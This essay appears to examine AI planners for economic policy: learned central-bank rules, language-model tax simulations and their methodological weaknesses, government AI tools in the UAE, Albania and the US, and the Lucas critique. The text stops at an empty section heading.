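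If people believe the bank's promise of 2 per cent inflation and the bank keeps it, output stays normal and the loss is 4. But once people expect 2 per cent, the bank can reduce the loss to 2 by allowing 3 per cent, which raises output by one point. People who understand this will stop expecting 2 per cent, which gives the bank a reason to allow even more inflation. This ends only when people expect 4 per cent and get it. Output is then back to normal and the loss is 8, twice what it would have been if the bank had kept its promise, even though the bank made the best choice available each time.

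Kydland and Prescott made this argument in 1977 and concluded that control theory could not be applied to economic planning when people have rational expectations. Flak replies that reinforcement learning may escape part of the criticism, since it has produced programs that beat skilled players at games such as chess and Go, where opponents also think ahead. The comparison is limited because a central bank usually wants the public to predict what it will do, while a chess program plays no worse if its opponent fails to predict its next move.

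Flak's equations show how valuable well-founded expectations can be. After a quarter of 4 per cent inflation, his simulated public expects inflation to be about 1.5 percentage points higher than it would if it still believed the 2 per cent target. That adds about one percentage point to actual inflation. To offset this by weakening demand, the central bank would have to reduce output by about 4 per cent.

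A simple rule that people can check may help to keep their expectations at the target. But in the training simulators used by Hinterlang and Tänzer and by Flak, people don't know the rule, so being easy to understand doesn't improve a rule's results, which biases the comparison in favour of complicated rules. In the Bundesbank study's neural-network economy, the best network's loss was 11 per cent lower than that of the best learned linear rule, and a small improvement in expectations could outweigh that difference. Hinterlang and Tänzer accept that complex rules are harder to communicate and that central banks depend on credibility. They suggest using charts to show how a network responds to inflation and output.

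A neural network could also be predictable if the bank published it and promised to follow it, because anyone could then enter the latest figures and find the next interest rate. People would still have to believe that the bank wouldn't retrain it when its answers became inconvenient. A bank can change the Taylor rule too, but anyone can see that cutting its inflation coefficient from 1.5 to 1.2 weakens the response to inflation. Retraining may change every weight in a network, and people outside the bank would have to work out whether it now responded less strongly to inflation.

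## Language models as tax planner and as taxpayers

Anyone can change the rule a language model follows by rewriting its instructions in plain English, whereas a central bank would have to retrain its neural network to change its rule. In 2025, two groups built tax simulations in which language models play both the government and the taxpayers. To imitate a particular taxpayer, the model follows a written description called a persona.

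### Learning by rereading past results

The planners described so far mostly learned by changing the weights of a neural network, often over millions of steps. A language model used as a planner keeps its weights fixed. After each trial, the software adds the result to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, and asks for a new proposal. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Suppose the planner in the earlier one-worker example has tried taxes of 20, 40 and 80 per cent and collected 16, 24 and 16. Its next prompt lists these results, and the model proposes 50 per cent, which is the best rate. It may have worked this out from the three results. But its training data include many explanations of how revenue first rises and then falls as a tax goes up, so it might have proposed a middling rate without seeing any results, and we can't tell which happened from the proposal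 alone.

### A hundred workers with biographies

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers in its tax experiments. The researchers drew each worker's skill from a distribution fitted to the 2023 American Community Survey, and added an age, an occupation and a biography written by a language model. One worker is a 32-year-old who runs a small technology company and feels that higher taxes are "a punishment for success". Another is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. The researchers sampled these characteristics separately, so the simulated population only roughly reflects how they combine in real people.

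At each step, a worker reads its income before and after tax, its tax rate, its equal share of the revenue and its recent history. It then chooses how many hours to work that week, from 0 to 100, and earns its skill multiplied by its hours. In one version of the simulation, its utility depends only on money and work, as in the AI Economist. In the other, the model also decides, in character, whether the worker is satisfied with the tax, and the penalty for dissatisfaction can halve the worker's utility.

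The prompts make the workers behave less like people than their biographies suggest. In one prompt, the worker is told that reducing its labour reduced its utility, so it should work more than 10 hours. This amounts to an instruction to maximise a formula. In the version without satisfaction, it makes the workers much like Zheng and colleagues' rational agents, and their biographies have little influence on their choices.

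The planner sets rates for the seven US income brackets, starting from a flat tax or the actual US rates. It can change each rate by up to 20 percentage points once per simulated tax year. Its prompt contains the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best schedule so far. Early prompts encourage it to try new rates, and later ones tell it to settle on rates that worked. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, for both the planner and the workers.

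A standard run has 3,000 steps and a tax year has 128, so the planner gets only about 23 attempts. The researchers also tried other lengths of tax year:

| Steps in a tax year | Schedules tried (approx.) | Welfare, as share of estimated optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 23 | 90.0% |

Short tax years led to worse taxes even when the planner had plenty of attempts. Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax schedule, so with short years the planner evaluated its taxes before workers had adjusted, as in the one-worker example.

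### How the Saez comparison worked

With seven brackets and the satisfaction verdicts, the language model's schedule beat the US rates on social welfare by 93 per cent, and a schedule labelled "Saez" beat them by 114 per cent. The Saez schedule also scored higher than the language model's with three brackets and no verdicts. Karten and colleagues report that the language model fell short by between 10 and 35 per cent across the two settings, yet they claim in their abstract that the planner improves welfare "relative to Saez solutions".

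The researchers made the seven-bracket "Saez" schedule by trying a grid of changes to the language model's schedule and keeping the best one, because they could not estimate a single elasticity for the Saez formula. This ordinary search improved on the model's schedule by about 10 per cent. They used the formula for the three-bracket version, but estimated its inputs near the language model's solution.

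Karten and colleagues argue that the formula needs such a starting point, because elasticities change when taxes do. If so, a language model could find a promising region for a more exact method to search. But they report no search that started from the US rates, so it is unclear whether the language model was needed. They also don't compare the planner with a program that changes rates at random and keeps the best result.

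The satisfaction penalty makes the 93 per cent gain hard to interpret. Suppose each worker has a utility of 100 when satisfied and 50 when dissatisfied. If all workers disliked the US rates and approved of the new ones, welfare would rise by 100 per cent even if no one's money or hours changed. For one worker the researchers followed, the penalty had almost disappeared by the last tax year, so changes in satisfaction may account for much of the gain.

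The researchers print the reasoning behind one such verdict. An entrepreneur keeps 68 per cent of the next dollar, above a target of 65, and pays 22 per cent of income in tax overall, below a limit of 25, so the verdict is "satisfied". The entrepreneur's printed biography contains neither threshold, so the language model probably supplied them. A planner that adjusts taxes to satisfy this worker is learning what taxes Llama predicts an entrepreneur will tolerate.

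### Voting planners in and out

In another version, the workers vote for a planner at the end of each tax year. Candidates publish their proposed rates and their reasoning. One candidate plans to win over entrepreneurs with lower taxes on middle incomes, and expects teachers to accept this if taxes rise slightly on the highest incomes.

Karten and colleagues describe two runs. In the first, two of the three workers kept electing each other. They had utilities of about 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower. The researchers call this a tyranny of the majority that nobody programmed, but any self-interested agents might do the same, because two voters out of three can always outvote the third.

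In the second run, 100 workers replaced the planner almost every year. Welfare jumped when a planner chose a very good tax schedule and drifted under poor ones. The researchers conclude that elections can do better than a fixed optimal tax, but a temporary peak is weak evidence for this, because with frequent turnover many schedules are tried and some will score well by luck. A better test would compare average welfare over many runs with and without elections. Karten and colleagues also claim that elections weaken the Lucas critique, but their voters are artificial, like their taxpayers, whereas real people voted in the Democratic AI experiments.

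### TaxAgent and its baselines

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households for 120 months with the language model Qwen-Turbo. Each household has a name, age, city and job. Every month it states its willingness to work and the share of its money it will spend, both as numbers between 0 and 1, and every quarter it reviews its past decisions. Prices and wages rise when demand exceeds supply and fall when it doesn't.

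The planner receives every household's income and wealth, the past tax rates, and recent figures for equality and productivity. It is then prompted to choose the rates that are best for society. Wang and colleagues scored the results by multiplying equality by productivity, which they define as average wealth. TaxAgent scored about as well as the US rates and the Saez tax for the first 40 months, and higher than both after that. The economy without taxes scored lowest throughout.

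The Saez tax was probably a weak opponent. If $F$ is the share of households that earn less than $z$, $f$ the density of households at that income and $e$ the elasticity, the paper gives the marginal rate as

$$\frac{(1-F)+e\,z\,f}{1+e\,f}$$

This formula has $F$ where the original Saez formula has $G$, the planner's weight on higher earners. With an elasticity of zero, this formula sets a rate of 100 per cent for the poorest household, 50 per cent at the median and zero for the richest. When income is measured in dollars, a higher elasticity raises the rate, whereas in the original it lowers the rate. Wang and colleagues blame the Saez tax's poor long-run results on its high rates for low earners. If the simulation used the formula as printed, those high rates came at least partly from a mistake in the formula.

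The result without taxes is also odd. The untaxed economy was the most productive in the AI Economist, but in TaxAgent's simulation it did poorly on both productivity and equality. More than 10 per cent of its households were out of work, compared with 2 to 5 per cent under the other systems. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their simulation is more realistic than traditional models. Redistribution may have supported demand, or the language model may have answered differently when its prompt described no taxes, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

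### A town where money stops moving

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) studies how language models behave as a population, without a tax planner. The researchers simulated Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 100 agents that work, buy food, and in some cases own businesses and set prices. The software accounts for every rupee, so the researchers can trace where money goes. They analysed 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks.

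When tourists arrived at twelve times the rate, business revenue rose 4.6-fold. Fifty per cent more businesses made sales, and each took in about three times as much. But total wages rose only 3 per cent, which could be due to chance, and owners changed the prices of only 0.3 per cent of menu items.

Giving the agents cash also had little effect. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7 per cent of it 13 simulated days later. By two estimates, they spent 3 to 4 per cent of the money, compared with 20 to 50 per cent for human households.

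Some of this follows from the design. Food is the only purchase the paper lists among the agents' actions, so an agent with extra money had little to spend it on. Studies of human households also usually track spending for months. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus may have made prices sticky, and say they aren't claiming the agents are irrational. They suggest that reminding owners they can raise wages might be enough to get money circulating, which would disprove their explanation, but they didn't test this.

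The experiment has better controls than either tax study. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance, reused the same random seeds across conditions, and checked that a different town layout barely changed the economic results. But they did not run a comparison with simple programmed agents, which would have shown how much of the result depends on language models.

A tax planner tuned on this town would learn that giving money to the poor hardly affects demand. It might also need long simulation runs, because wealth rankings changed slowly. The correlation between agents' initial and final rankings was 0.96 after two weeks, 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 in the only run of 26 weeks. Regmi and colleagues argue that researchers should fix the flow of money before they add governance.

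### Changing the model or a sentence

When Regmi and colleagues replaced the agents' language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they measured changed. Median wealth fell by 23 per cent, and 62 per cent more agents moved between wealth groups. gpt-oss-20b also failed more than twice as often at using the economic tools, so some of the difference may come from these failures rather than from different economic choices. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though that test had only six pairs of runs.

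Wang and colleagues report that TaxAgent has "low sensitivity" to its language model. They tried two other models, and TaxAgent still did best in the long term, apart from a slight drop with GPT-4o after month 100. But they changed only the planner's model, while the households, whose behaviour determines the results of every tax, still used the original one.

In the LLM Economist, welfare reached 90 per cent of the estimated optimum with Llama as the planner, 97.8 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98.2 per cent with GPT-4o. Karten and colleagues conclude that more advanced models make better planners. The wording of the planner's prompt had a larger effect than the choice of model. In a separate test, removing the instruction to settle on rates that had worked lowered welfare from 84.9 to 63.0 per cent of the optimum.

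In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) tested the wording of household prompts in a copy of EconAgent, an earlier simulation whose households make almost the same decisions as TaxAgent's. EconAgent's developers had reported that it reproduced two well-known patterns, in which output and inflation both tend to be lower when unemployment is higher. Itkin found that the output pattern was even stronger when households decided whether to work by tossing a coin. The simulation calculates output from the number of people at work, so reproducing this pattern is not evidence that the households are realistic.

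The pattern for inflation did depend on behaviour. Itkin collected thousands of household decisions from a DeepSeek model, fitted a simple equation to them and simulated the economy with that. The table shows the correlation between unemployment and inflation, which was −0.62 in the original simulation:

| Prompt | Inflation described plainly | Inflation described dramatically |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −0.43 | 0.04 |
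| Reason first | −0.73 | −0.66 |

Other models given the reasoning prompt produced correlations of −0.78 and −0.84. An economist using these simulated households to choose an interest rate could reach a different answer just by adding the reasoning prompt.

Other simulations give mixed results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that apparently minor design choices changed the results of a game and a simulated social network, by amounts that varied between models. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), interaction between agents amplified the effect of changing a persona for three model families and dampened it for a fourth. But in an epidemic simulation, *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) found that changing the agents' names made no significant difference. The effect of wording therefore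 has to be measured in each simulation, and neither tax study measured it for the taxpayers.

### Did the planners discover anything?

TaxAgent's planner began with the US rates in its prompt, which are 10, 12, 22, 24, 32, 35 and 37 per cent. In the example Wang and colleagues print, it changed them to 10, 15, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45. The new rates are multiples of five that follow the US pattern and rise a little more steeply. The planner may have used the data on households' incomes, but it could have produced this schedule without them.

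A similar doubt applies to the simulated taxpayers. TaxAgent prompts households to pay attention to the tax rates because they may have changed, then to consider the tax they have to pay and state their willingness to work. Real workers don't get a monthly reminder to reconsider their hours. In experiments with people, psychologists worry about demand effects, where participants do what they think the experimenter expects. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how taxpayers are supposed to respond, and this prompt makes the expected answer obvious.

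To test for recall, researchers could shuffle the past results in the planner's prompt and see whether its proposals change. They could also describe the same problem without mentioning taxes, or simulate workers who respond to tax in the opposite way from the textbook, so that remembered advice would lower welfare. Neither tax study reports such a test. The drop to 63 per cent in the LLM Economist suggests that past results matter, but the missing instruction was to stick with rates that had scored well, which only requires copying the best schedule from the prompt.

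Karten and colleagues see an advantage in agents that explain themselves in words, because researchers can inspect their reasons. These explanations revealed that the entrepreneur had invented thresholds. They are less helpful for detecting recall, because a model can give a sensible economic reason for a tax schedule whether it learned that reason from the simulation or from a textbook.

### Letting the model test its ideas first

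*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model either set taxes directly, or proposed several policies, ran each in a simulated US economy and chose among them based on the results. The simulated households were behavioural clones trained on a US survey of consumer spending, so only the planner was a language model.

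When the goal was economic output, testing policies before deciding led to lower and less progressive income taxes. By 2025, simulated output was 8.9 per cent higher than under decisions made without testing, or 10.3 per cent higher in a version with an epidemic. When the goal was social welfare, testing led to higher taxes, which raised welfare by 34 per cent and lowered output by 11 per cent.

This suggests that the model's general knowledge was not enough to find the best policy for this economy. But the same simulator both helped choose the policies and scored them, so any errors in it would favour the planner that had learned to exploit them. The experiment also used only one language model and five random seeds.

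The extra output came mainly from people working more, which is what the clones predict least well. In Mi and colleagues' tests on survey data from later years, they explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in how much individuals changed their hours. In the simulation with an epidemic, the lower taxes raised total hours by 15 per cent compared with the direct decisions, more than twice the rise in labour supply in Iceland's tax-free year. A permanent tax cut would normally produce a smaller response than a brief one of the same size, so the clones probably react too strongly unless the direct decisions had set very high taxes.

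None of these projects tested a language model's tax on human participants, even in a game. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), none of the models tested cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma at a rate within the human range. Success with simulated taxpayers is therefore a poor substitute for a trial with people.

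## Governments that use AI to draft rules or decide contracts

The language models in the tax simulations chose rates for imaginary households. The governments of the United Arab Emirates, Albania and the United States plan to use AI on real laws, contracts and regulations, but mostly to write, compare or sort text.

### The Emirati plan to revise laws

On 14 April 2025, the UAE Cabinet approved a new Regulatory Intelligence Office. According to the Dubai Media Office, the office will bring together all federal and local laws and use AI to connect them with court rulings, official procedures and public services. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the system will track the daily impact of laws on people and the economy and regularly suggest changes, according to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad. Cabinet officials later described the system as a way to draft, develop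 and implement regulations, according to the government portal UAE Legislation.

Connecting laws with rulings is legal research. It lets a drafter immediately spot a clause that courts have read in two ways and reword it. Tracking a law's effect on the economy is much harder, and is the only part of the plan that resembles a planner's work. Suppose the government cuts the fee for registering a company, and registrations rise by 5 per cent the next month. From the data alone, officials can't tell how many of those companies would have registered anyway. A researcher with a simulated economy can run the same month again without the cut. Daily figures also show only people's first reactions, and planners in the simulations chose bad taxes when they judged a rate before workers had adjusted to it.

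Somebody would also have to weigh a law's effects against each other. A law that lowers rents may slow construction, and "people and the economy" is too broad a goal to determine which matters more. The Cabinet could choose a social welfare function, or officials could judge each suggestion separately. The prime minister described the AI as only suggesting changes, so those who already have the authority to adopt them would keep it.

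At the launch, Emirati authorities estimated that the system could cut the time needed to process new legislation by up to 70 per cent, according to Fast Company Middle East. Faster processing doesn't make a law better. The law firm Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) reports that the prime minister also promised more precision. Outsiders could check the promise of precision if the government published the AI's suggestions next to the changes it adopted. It is not established what the system has produced since the launch.

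### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet member called Diella, an AI system with the face and voice of a woman in traditional dress. He promised that Diella would decide all public tenders, in which firms bid for government contracts, and make them completely free of corruption (Dawn, 2025).

Diella was already an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The government had developed it with Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). According to official figures at the time, it had helped issue 36,600 documents, a clerical task very different from awarding public contracts.

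Diella's legal position was weaker than the announcement implied. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers and made Rama responsible for its "establishment and functioning". DW dates the cabinet's approval to 15 September, while AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* dates the decree to 19 September. The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an "AI minister" had no constitutional basis.

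Parliament hardly discussed any of this. When the government showed a video speech by Diella on 18 September, opposition members protested and the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. The opposition claimed the government would use Diella to hide corruption but, as Fortune noted, did not explain how.

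Corruption can determine who wins a contract before any bid arrives. Suppose a ministry will pay up to €10 million for servers. Two firms could supply them for €7 million and €8 million, but the specification demands a certificate that only a third firm holds, and that firm bids €9.9 million. An evaluator who can't be bribed will still find only one valid bid and award the contract at €9.9 million. Using software to evaluate the bids would also make the award look less corrupt than it was.

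In December 2025, a court ordered measures against eight people, and the director general and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that runs e-Albania and oversees the AI system Diella, went under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect the two belonged to a criminal group that manipulated public procurement, according to Tirana Times (2025). *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* (Albanian Daily News) reports that the investigation covers 12 tenders, most of them for server maintenance, whose winners may have been chosen in advance. These are allegations, and they concern people rather than software, but they show why it matters who controls Diella, since firms may still be able to bribe the officials who configure it.

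It was also hard for outsiders to check what the program did. A month after the announcement, the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision, according to DW. Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that in February 2026 Diella was still a chatbot and there was no public evidence that it made decisions by itself.

The court case in that title is about Diella's appearance. The actor Anila Bisha says she agreed in December 2024 to let the government use her face and voice for one year, and only for the assistant on e-Albania. She is seeking €1 million in damages and has asked the court to suspend the use of her image. The government says her claim has no basis. Lawyers see the case mainly as a dispute over personal data, so a ruling might not settle whether an AI system can be a minister.

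### From deciding tenders to assisting with them

By November 2026, Rama was describing a more modest role for Diella. He said the government was now ready to start building its new electronic procurement system, more than a year after he had announced that Diella would decide tenders. People will still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's account of the event. Under the plan, Diella would oversee technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings, and the examination and scoring of bids. It would also compile a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect the paperwork themselves.

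A system that checks specifications as well as scoring bids is an improvement on one that only scores bids, because it could compare a new specification with hundreds of earlier ones and flag a certificate that nobody had required before. But someone would still have to act on the warning, and in the server example that person may be the one who added the requirement.

Rama also said that the process will not be closed off on Diella's screen, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", and that anyone with concerns will be able to check it by hand, as quoted in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. He announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella.

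The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has said that the government aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year. The Media and Information Agency's notice of this, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, is undated, so the target could be 2026 or 2027, though Rama's statement in November makes 2027 more likely. The government still claims only clerical output for Diella, namely more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents on e-Albania, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

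At the November event, Rama gave figures that could serve as a baseline for the new system. Tenders without open competition fell from 31 per cent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the previous year. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts received only one bid, compared with 32.3 per cent in the EU. These figures predate the new system, so they can't be credited to AI. They also don't capture some of the corruption that Diella is supposed to prevent. For example, if a friend of the favoured firm obtained the same certificate and bid €9.95 million for the servers, the tender would count as a competition between two bidders.

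Albania has also used AI to translate its laws and bring them into line with EU law, according to *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026). The goal of that work is largely fixed in advance, because Albania wants to join the EU and has to match existing EU rules.

### Drafting and cutting regulations in the United States

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, among other things.

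The evidence that the plan exists is strong. ProPublica saw department records and notes of a meeting at which the general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. He wanted rules to go from idea to finished draft in 30 days, though complex ones can take months or years. According to the notes, he also said the department didn't need perfect rules, or even very good ones, but "good enough" ones.

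There is much less evidence that the department has used AI on an actual rule. One unnamed staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that AI had drafted a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. The rule was still unpublished at the time.

Unnamed staff also described a demonstration in December 2025 that more than 100 employees attended. They recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. They said he typed in a topic and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency sets out a planned rule. One staff member remembered that it lacked the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

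The presenter also reportedly called most of the preamble to such documents "word salad". But agencies use the preamble to explain why they chose a rule, and US law requires them to base their rules on reasoned decisions. If officials decide to relax pipeline inspections and then ask a model to explain why, the model may produce good reasons that nobody considered when making the decision, and readers of the finished document would be unable to tell.

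Under the plan, staff would check Gemini's drafts before the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviewed them. The officials proposing a rule would therefore still set its aim and issue it under their own authority. But careful checking takes expertise, and the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. Other experts told ProPublica that Gemini could save time as a research assistant if staff supervised it closely.

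Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for a wider federal effort. Four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to use AI in the same way at other agencies, and one dismissed the claim as marketing. But some other agencies have reported related tools. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has one that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, and several agencies are developing tools to sort public comments on proposed rules. The agencies' own reports leave little doubt that these tools exist, but they don't establish that any regulation has changed because of them.

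In July 2025, the Washington Post reported on an earlier, more ambitious plan in a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk. According to ProPublica's summary, the presentation proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, with software drafting the documents for lawyers to edit.

This plan has a numerical target, abolishing half of all regulations, which makes it look a little like a planner with an objective to maximise. But the target depends only on the number of rules, so abolishing a duplicate form would count as much as abolishing a pipeline inspection. A program that pursued this target would do best by removing the rules that took the least work to repeal, even if those rules prevented the most accidents.

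### How these tools differ from planners

The AI Economist searched for the tax schedule that scored best on a simulated population. None of the government systems is known to do anything similar:

| System | What it works from | What it produces or is meant to produce | Outcome it is known to optimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | Simulated incomes, belongings and prices | Tax rates | Equality times productivity, or weighted utility |
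| Emirati system | Laws, court rulings, data on public services | Drafts and suggested changes | None |
| Diella, as planned | Public registers and bids | Help with specifications, price ceilings and scoring | None |
| Gemini at the US Department of Transportation | A topic | Draft regulations | None |
| US Treasury tool | Existing regulations | Rules to rescind and draft documents | None |

A language model can still influence the content of a rule when it has no outcome to optimise. If an official asks for a draft on truck drivers' working hours and the model fills in a limit of 11 hours a day, that number may stay in the final rule because nobody has a reason to change it. A critic of the AI Economist's tax rates can check what they were designed to maximise and rerun the simulation with a different goal. The 11-hour limit has no such goal to check, and it may have come from an old regulation,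 another country's law or no identifiable source.

None of the Emirati, Albanian or American systems is known to have set a real tax or subsidy, and central banks still treat formulas as advice. It is not established whether a government elsewhere has used a learned planner for a real economic rule.

The price ceilings in the Albanian plan are the part most like the rules that researchers have trained planners to set, because firms will respond to them. Suppose the software set each ceiling 10 per cent above the last winning bid for similar work. Firms that knew this could always bid at the ceiling, which would rise by 61 per cent after five rounds even if their costs stayed the same. The government could look for such problems beforehand by letting simulated firms bid against the software, much as Zheng and colleagues let simulated workers respond to a tax.

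## Can a rule tuned on simulated people be trusted on real ones?

If a government tested its price-ceiling software by having simulated firms bid against it, real firms might still behave differently from the simulated ones. Economists have argued about versions of this problem since Robert Lucas set it out in 1976.

### Lucas's argument

Economists in the 1960s used large sets of equations, fitted to past data, to advise governments. In these data, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. Lucas explained why a government that tried to exploit this pattern could make it disappear.

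Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. This happens because a firm that sees the price of its product rise can't immediately tell whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising, so it hires a few extra workers. For years, inflation has varied around 2 per cent, and people expect 2 per cent. An economist who fits a line to those years gets

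$$\text{unemployment}=6-0.5\times\text{inflation}$$

Based on the line, the government could seemingly cut unemployment to 3 per cent by accepting 6 per cent inflation. If it tries this, unemployment does fall to 3 per cent at first. But once people expect 6 per cent inflation, firms no longer mistake it for demand, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent. A line fitted to the new data would start at 8 instead of 6.

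The slope can change too. If demand for individual products and the general price level are equally variable, a firm's best guess is that half of any surprise rise in its price comes from demand for its product. If a new policy makes the variance of the general price level nine times as large, that share falls to a tenth. Surprise inflation then has a fifth of its former effect on hiring.

Economists were using equations of the form $y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta)$, where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is the government's action and $\theta$ stands for the fitted numbers. Lucas argued that $\theta$ reflects people's decisions, which depend on the rule $\lambda$ that the government follows. The equation should therefore contain $\theta(\lambda)$, and data collected under one rule can be used to estimate its value only for that rule. To predict the effects of another rule, Lucas wanted economists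 to start from tastes (what people want) and technology (what they can produce), which he assumed stay fixed, and work out people's decisions afresh for each rule.

### How often it matters in practice

Christopher Sims replied in 1982 that governments rarely adopt a truly new rule. Most of their actions follow a familiar pattern, such as raising the interest rate by half a point, and people don't change their whole way of forecasting each time. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha made this idea testable in 2003 by defining a modest intervention as one small enough, compared with past surprises, that people would have no reason to think the rule had changed.

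Economists who looked for the instability that Lucas predicted often failed to find it. In 1995, Neil Ericsson and John Irons reported that the literature citing him contained almost no evidence that his critique mattered in practice. In 2003, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some forward-looking models, a type built to meet the critique, were less stable than older equations based only on past data.

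But statistical tests can miss instability. In 2001, Jesper Lindé reported simulating an economy in which the Lucas critique mattered a good deal, then running a standard test on samples as short as those economists have. The test could not reliably detect the problem. Glenn Rudebusch argued in 2005 that past shifts in US monetary policy had been too small to change the fitted equations noticeably.

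If Rudebusch is right, stable equations are good evidence about small policy changes but poor evidence about large ones. This is a problem for learned rules, which can differ greatly from past policy. The Bundesbank researchers expected the critique to matter little. But with inflation at 4 per cent, one of their learned rules sets an interest rate about 4 percentage points above the Taylor rule's, which borrowers would probably see as a departure from normal policy.

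### Agents that adapt to each tax

Zheng and colleagues write that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its agents adapt together with the tax. The agents do work out their decisions afresh for each tax, as Lucas wanted, but his remedy also requires the right tastes and technology. The researchers had to assume both, and if they gave the agents the wrong tastes, the agents will adapt to a new tax in the wrong way.

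Simulated agents can also mislead a planner if they lack an option that people have, such as hiding income. Suppose people's work responds to tax with an elasticity of 0.2, but hiding income raises the elasticity of their reported income to 0.5. With the values used earlier to illustrate the Saez formula ($G=0.2$ and $a=1.5$), the best tax rate is 52 per cent. A planner whose agents could not hide income would observe an elasticity of 0.2 and choose 73 per cent, however well the agents adapted.

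The simulated agents also know the current tax rates. A real worker might know only that 20 per cent of last year's pay went to tax, and not that her next unit of income will be taxed at 40 per cent. If she decides how much to work based on the 20 per cent figure, a change in the 40 per cent rate will affect her work less than the simulation predicts.

Zheng and colleagues defend using rational agents because taxation involves high stakes and people face it repeatedly. But a person with a 45-year career goes through only 45 tax years, while the agents trained for a billion steps, or ten million tax years at 100 steps per year. Zheng and colleagues also say that their method could include agents with limited rationality. In a direct comparison in the sharing game, more players preferred the rule trained on clones than the one trained on self-interested agents.

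Designers could estimate people's tastes from data instead of assuming them, but Tacchetti and colleagues warn that different tastes can explain the same behaviour, partly because people rarely take the actions that would reveal which tastes they have. A worker who has only ever faced a 20 per cent tax and always works 40 hours might work 40 hours at any tax rate, or might drop to 25 hours at 50 per cent. The best tax depends on which is true, and that can't be determined from her records.

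Even complete records can be misleading if they cover the wrong kind of tax. In the AI Economist's simulation, the elasticity measured under flat taxes was far below the value that worked best in the Saez formula.

### What people can plausibly forecast

Lucas's critique encouraged economists to assume rational expectations, an idea John Muth proposed in 1961. Under this assumption, people's forecasts match those of the economist's model, so their expectations change when policy changes in the model.

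Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, argues that rational expectations are implausible when a model contains many different households. In such a model, interest rates depend on how much wealth everyone in the economy holds and in what form, so someone who wants to forecast rates before taking out a mortgage would have to forecast the entire distribution of wealth. Economists call the resulting mathematical problem the "Monster equation". It is hard to solve even on their best computers, and Moll doubts that households solve it.

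He proposes that simulated people forecast prices directly, and sets three conditions: economists must be able to compute the model, the forecasts must agree with evidence about real expectations, and beliefs must respond to changes in the economy. The last condition gives some protection from the Lucas critique. A model whose households always expect 2 per cent inflation lacks that protection, while households that expect last year's inflation to continue will adjust their forecasts to a new policy after a year.

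Moll considers reinforcement learning one of the promising replacements, though he calls his case for them speculative. He wants it to describe how people form expectations, including their mistakes, whereas Zheng and colleagues used it mainly to find each agent's best response. The two uses give the same result only if people learn as much as the simulated agents do, and the artificial household in the Bank of England paper needed up to 375,000 simulated years to learn.

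Moll adds that mistaken optimism and pessimism may cause booms and crashes. A planner tuned on agents that never make such mistakes would not learn to guard against a panic.

### Clones that have seen only the old rules

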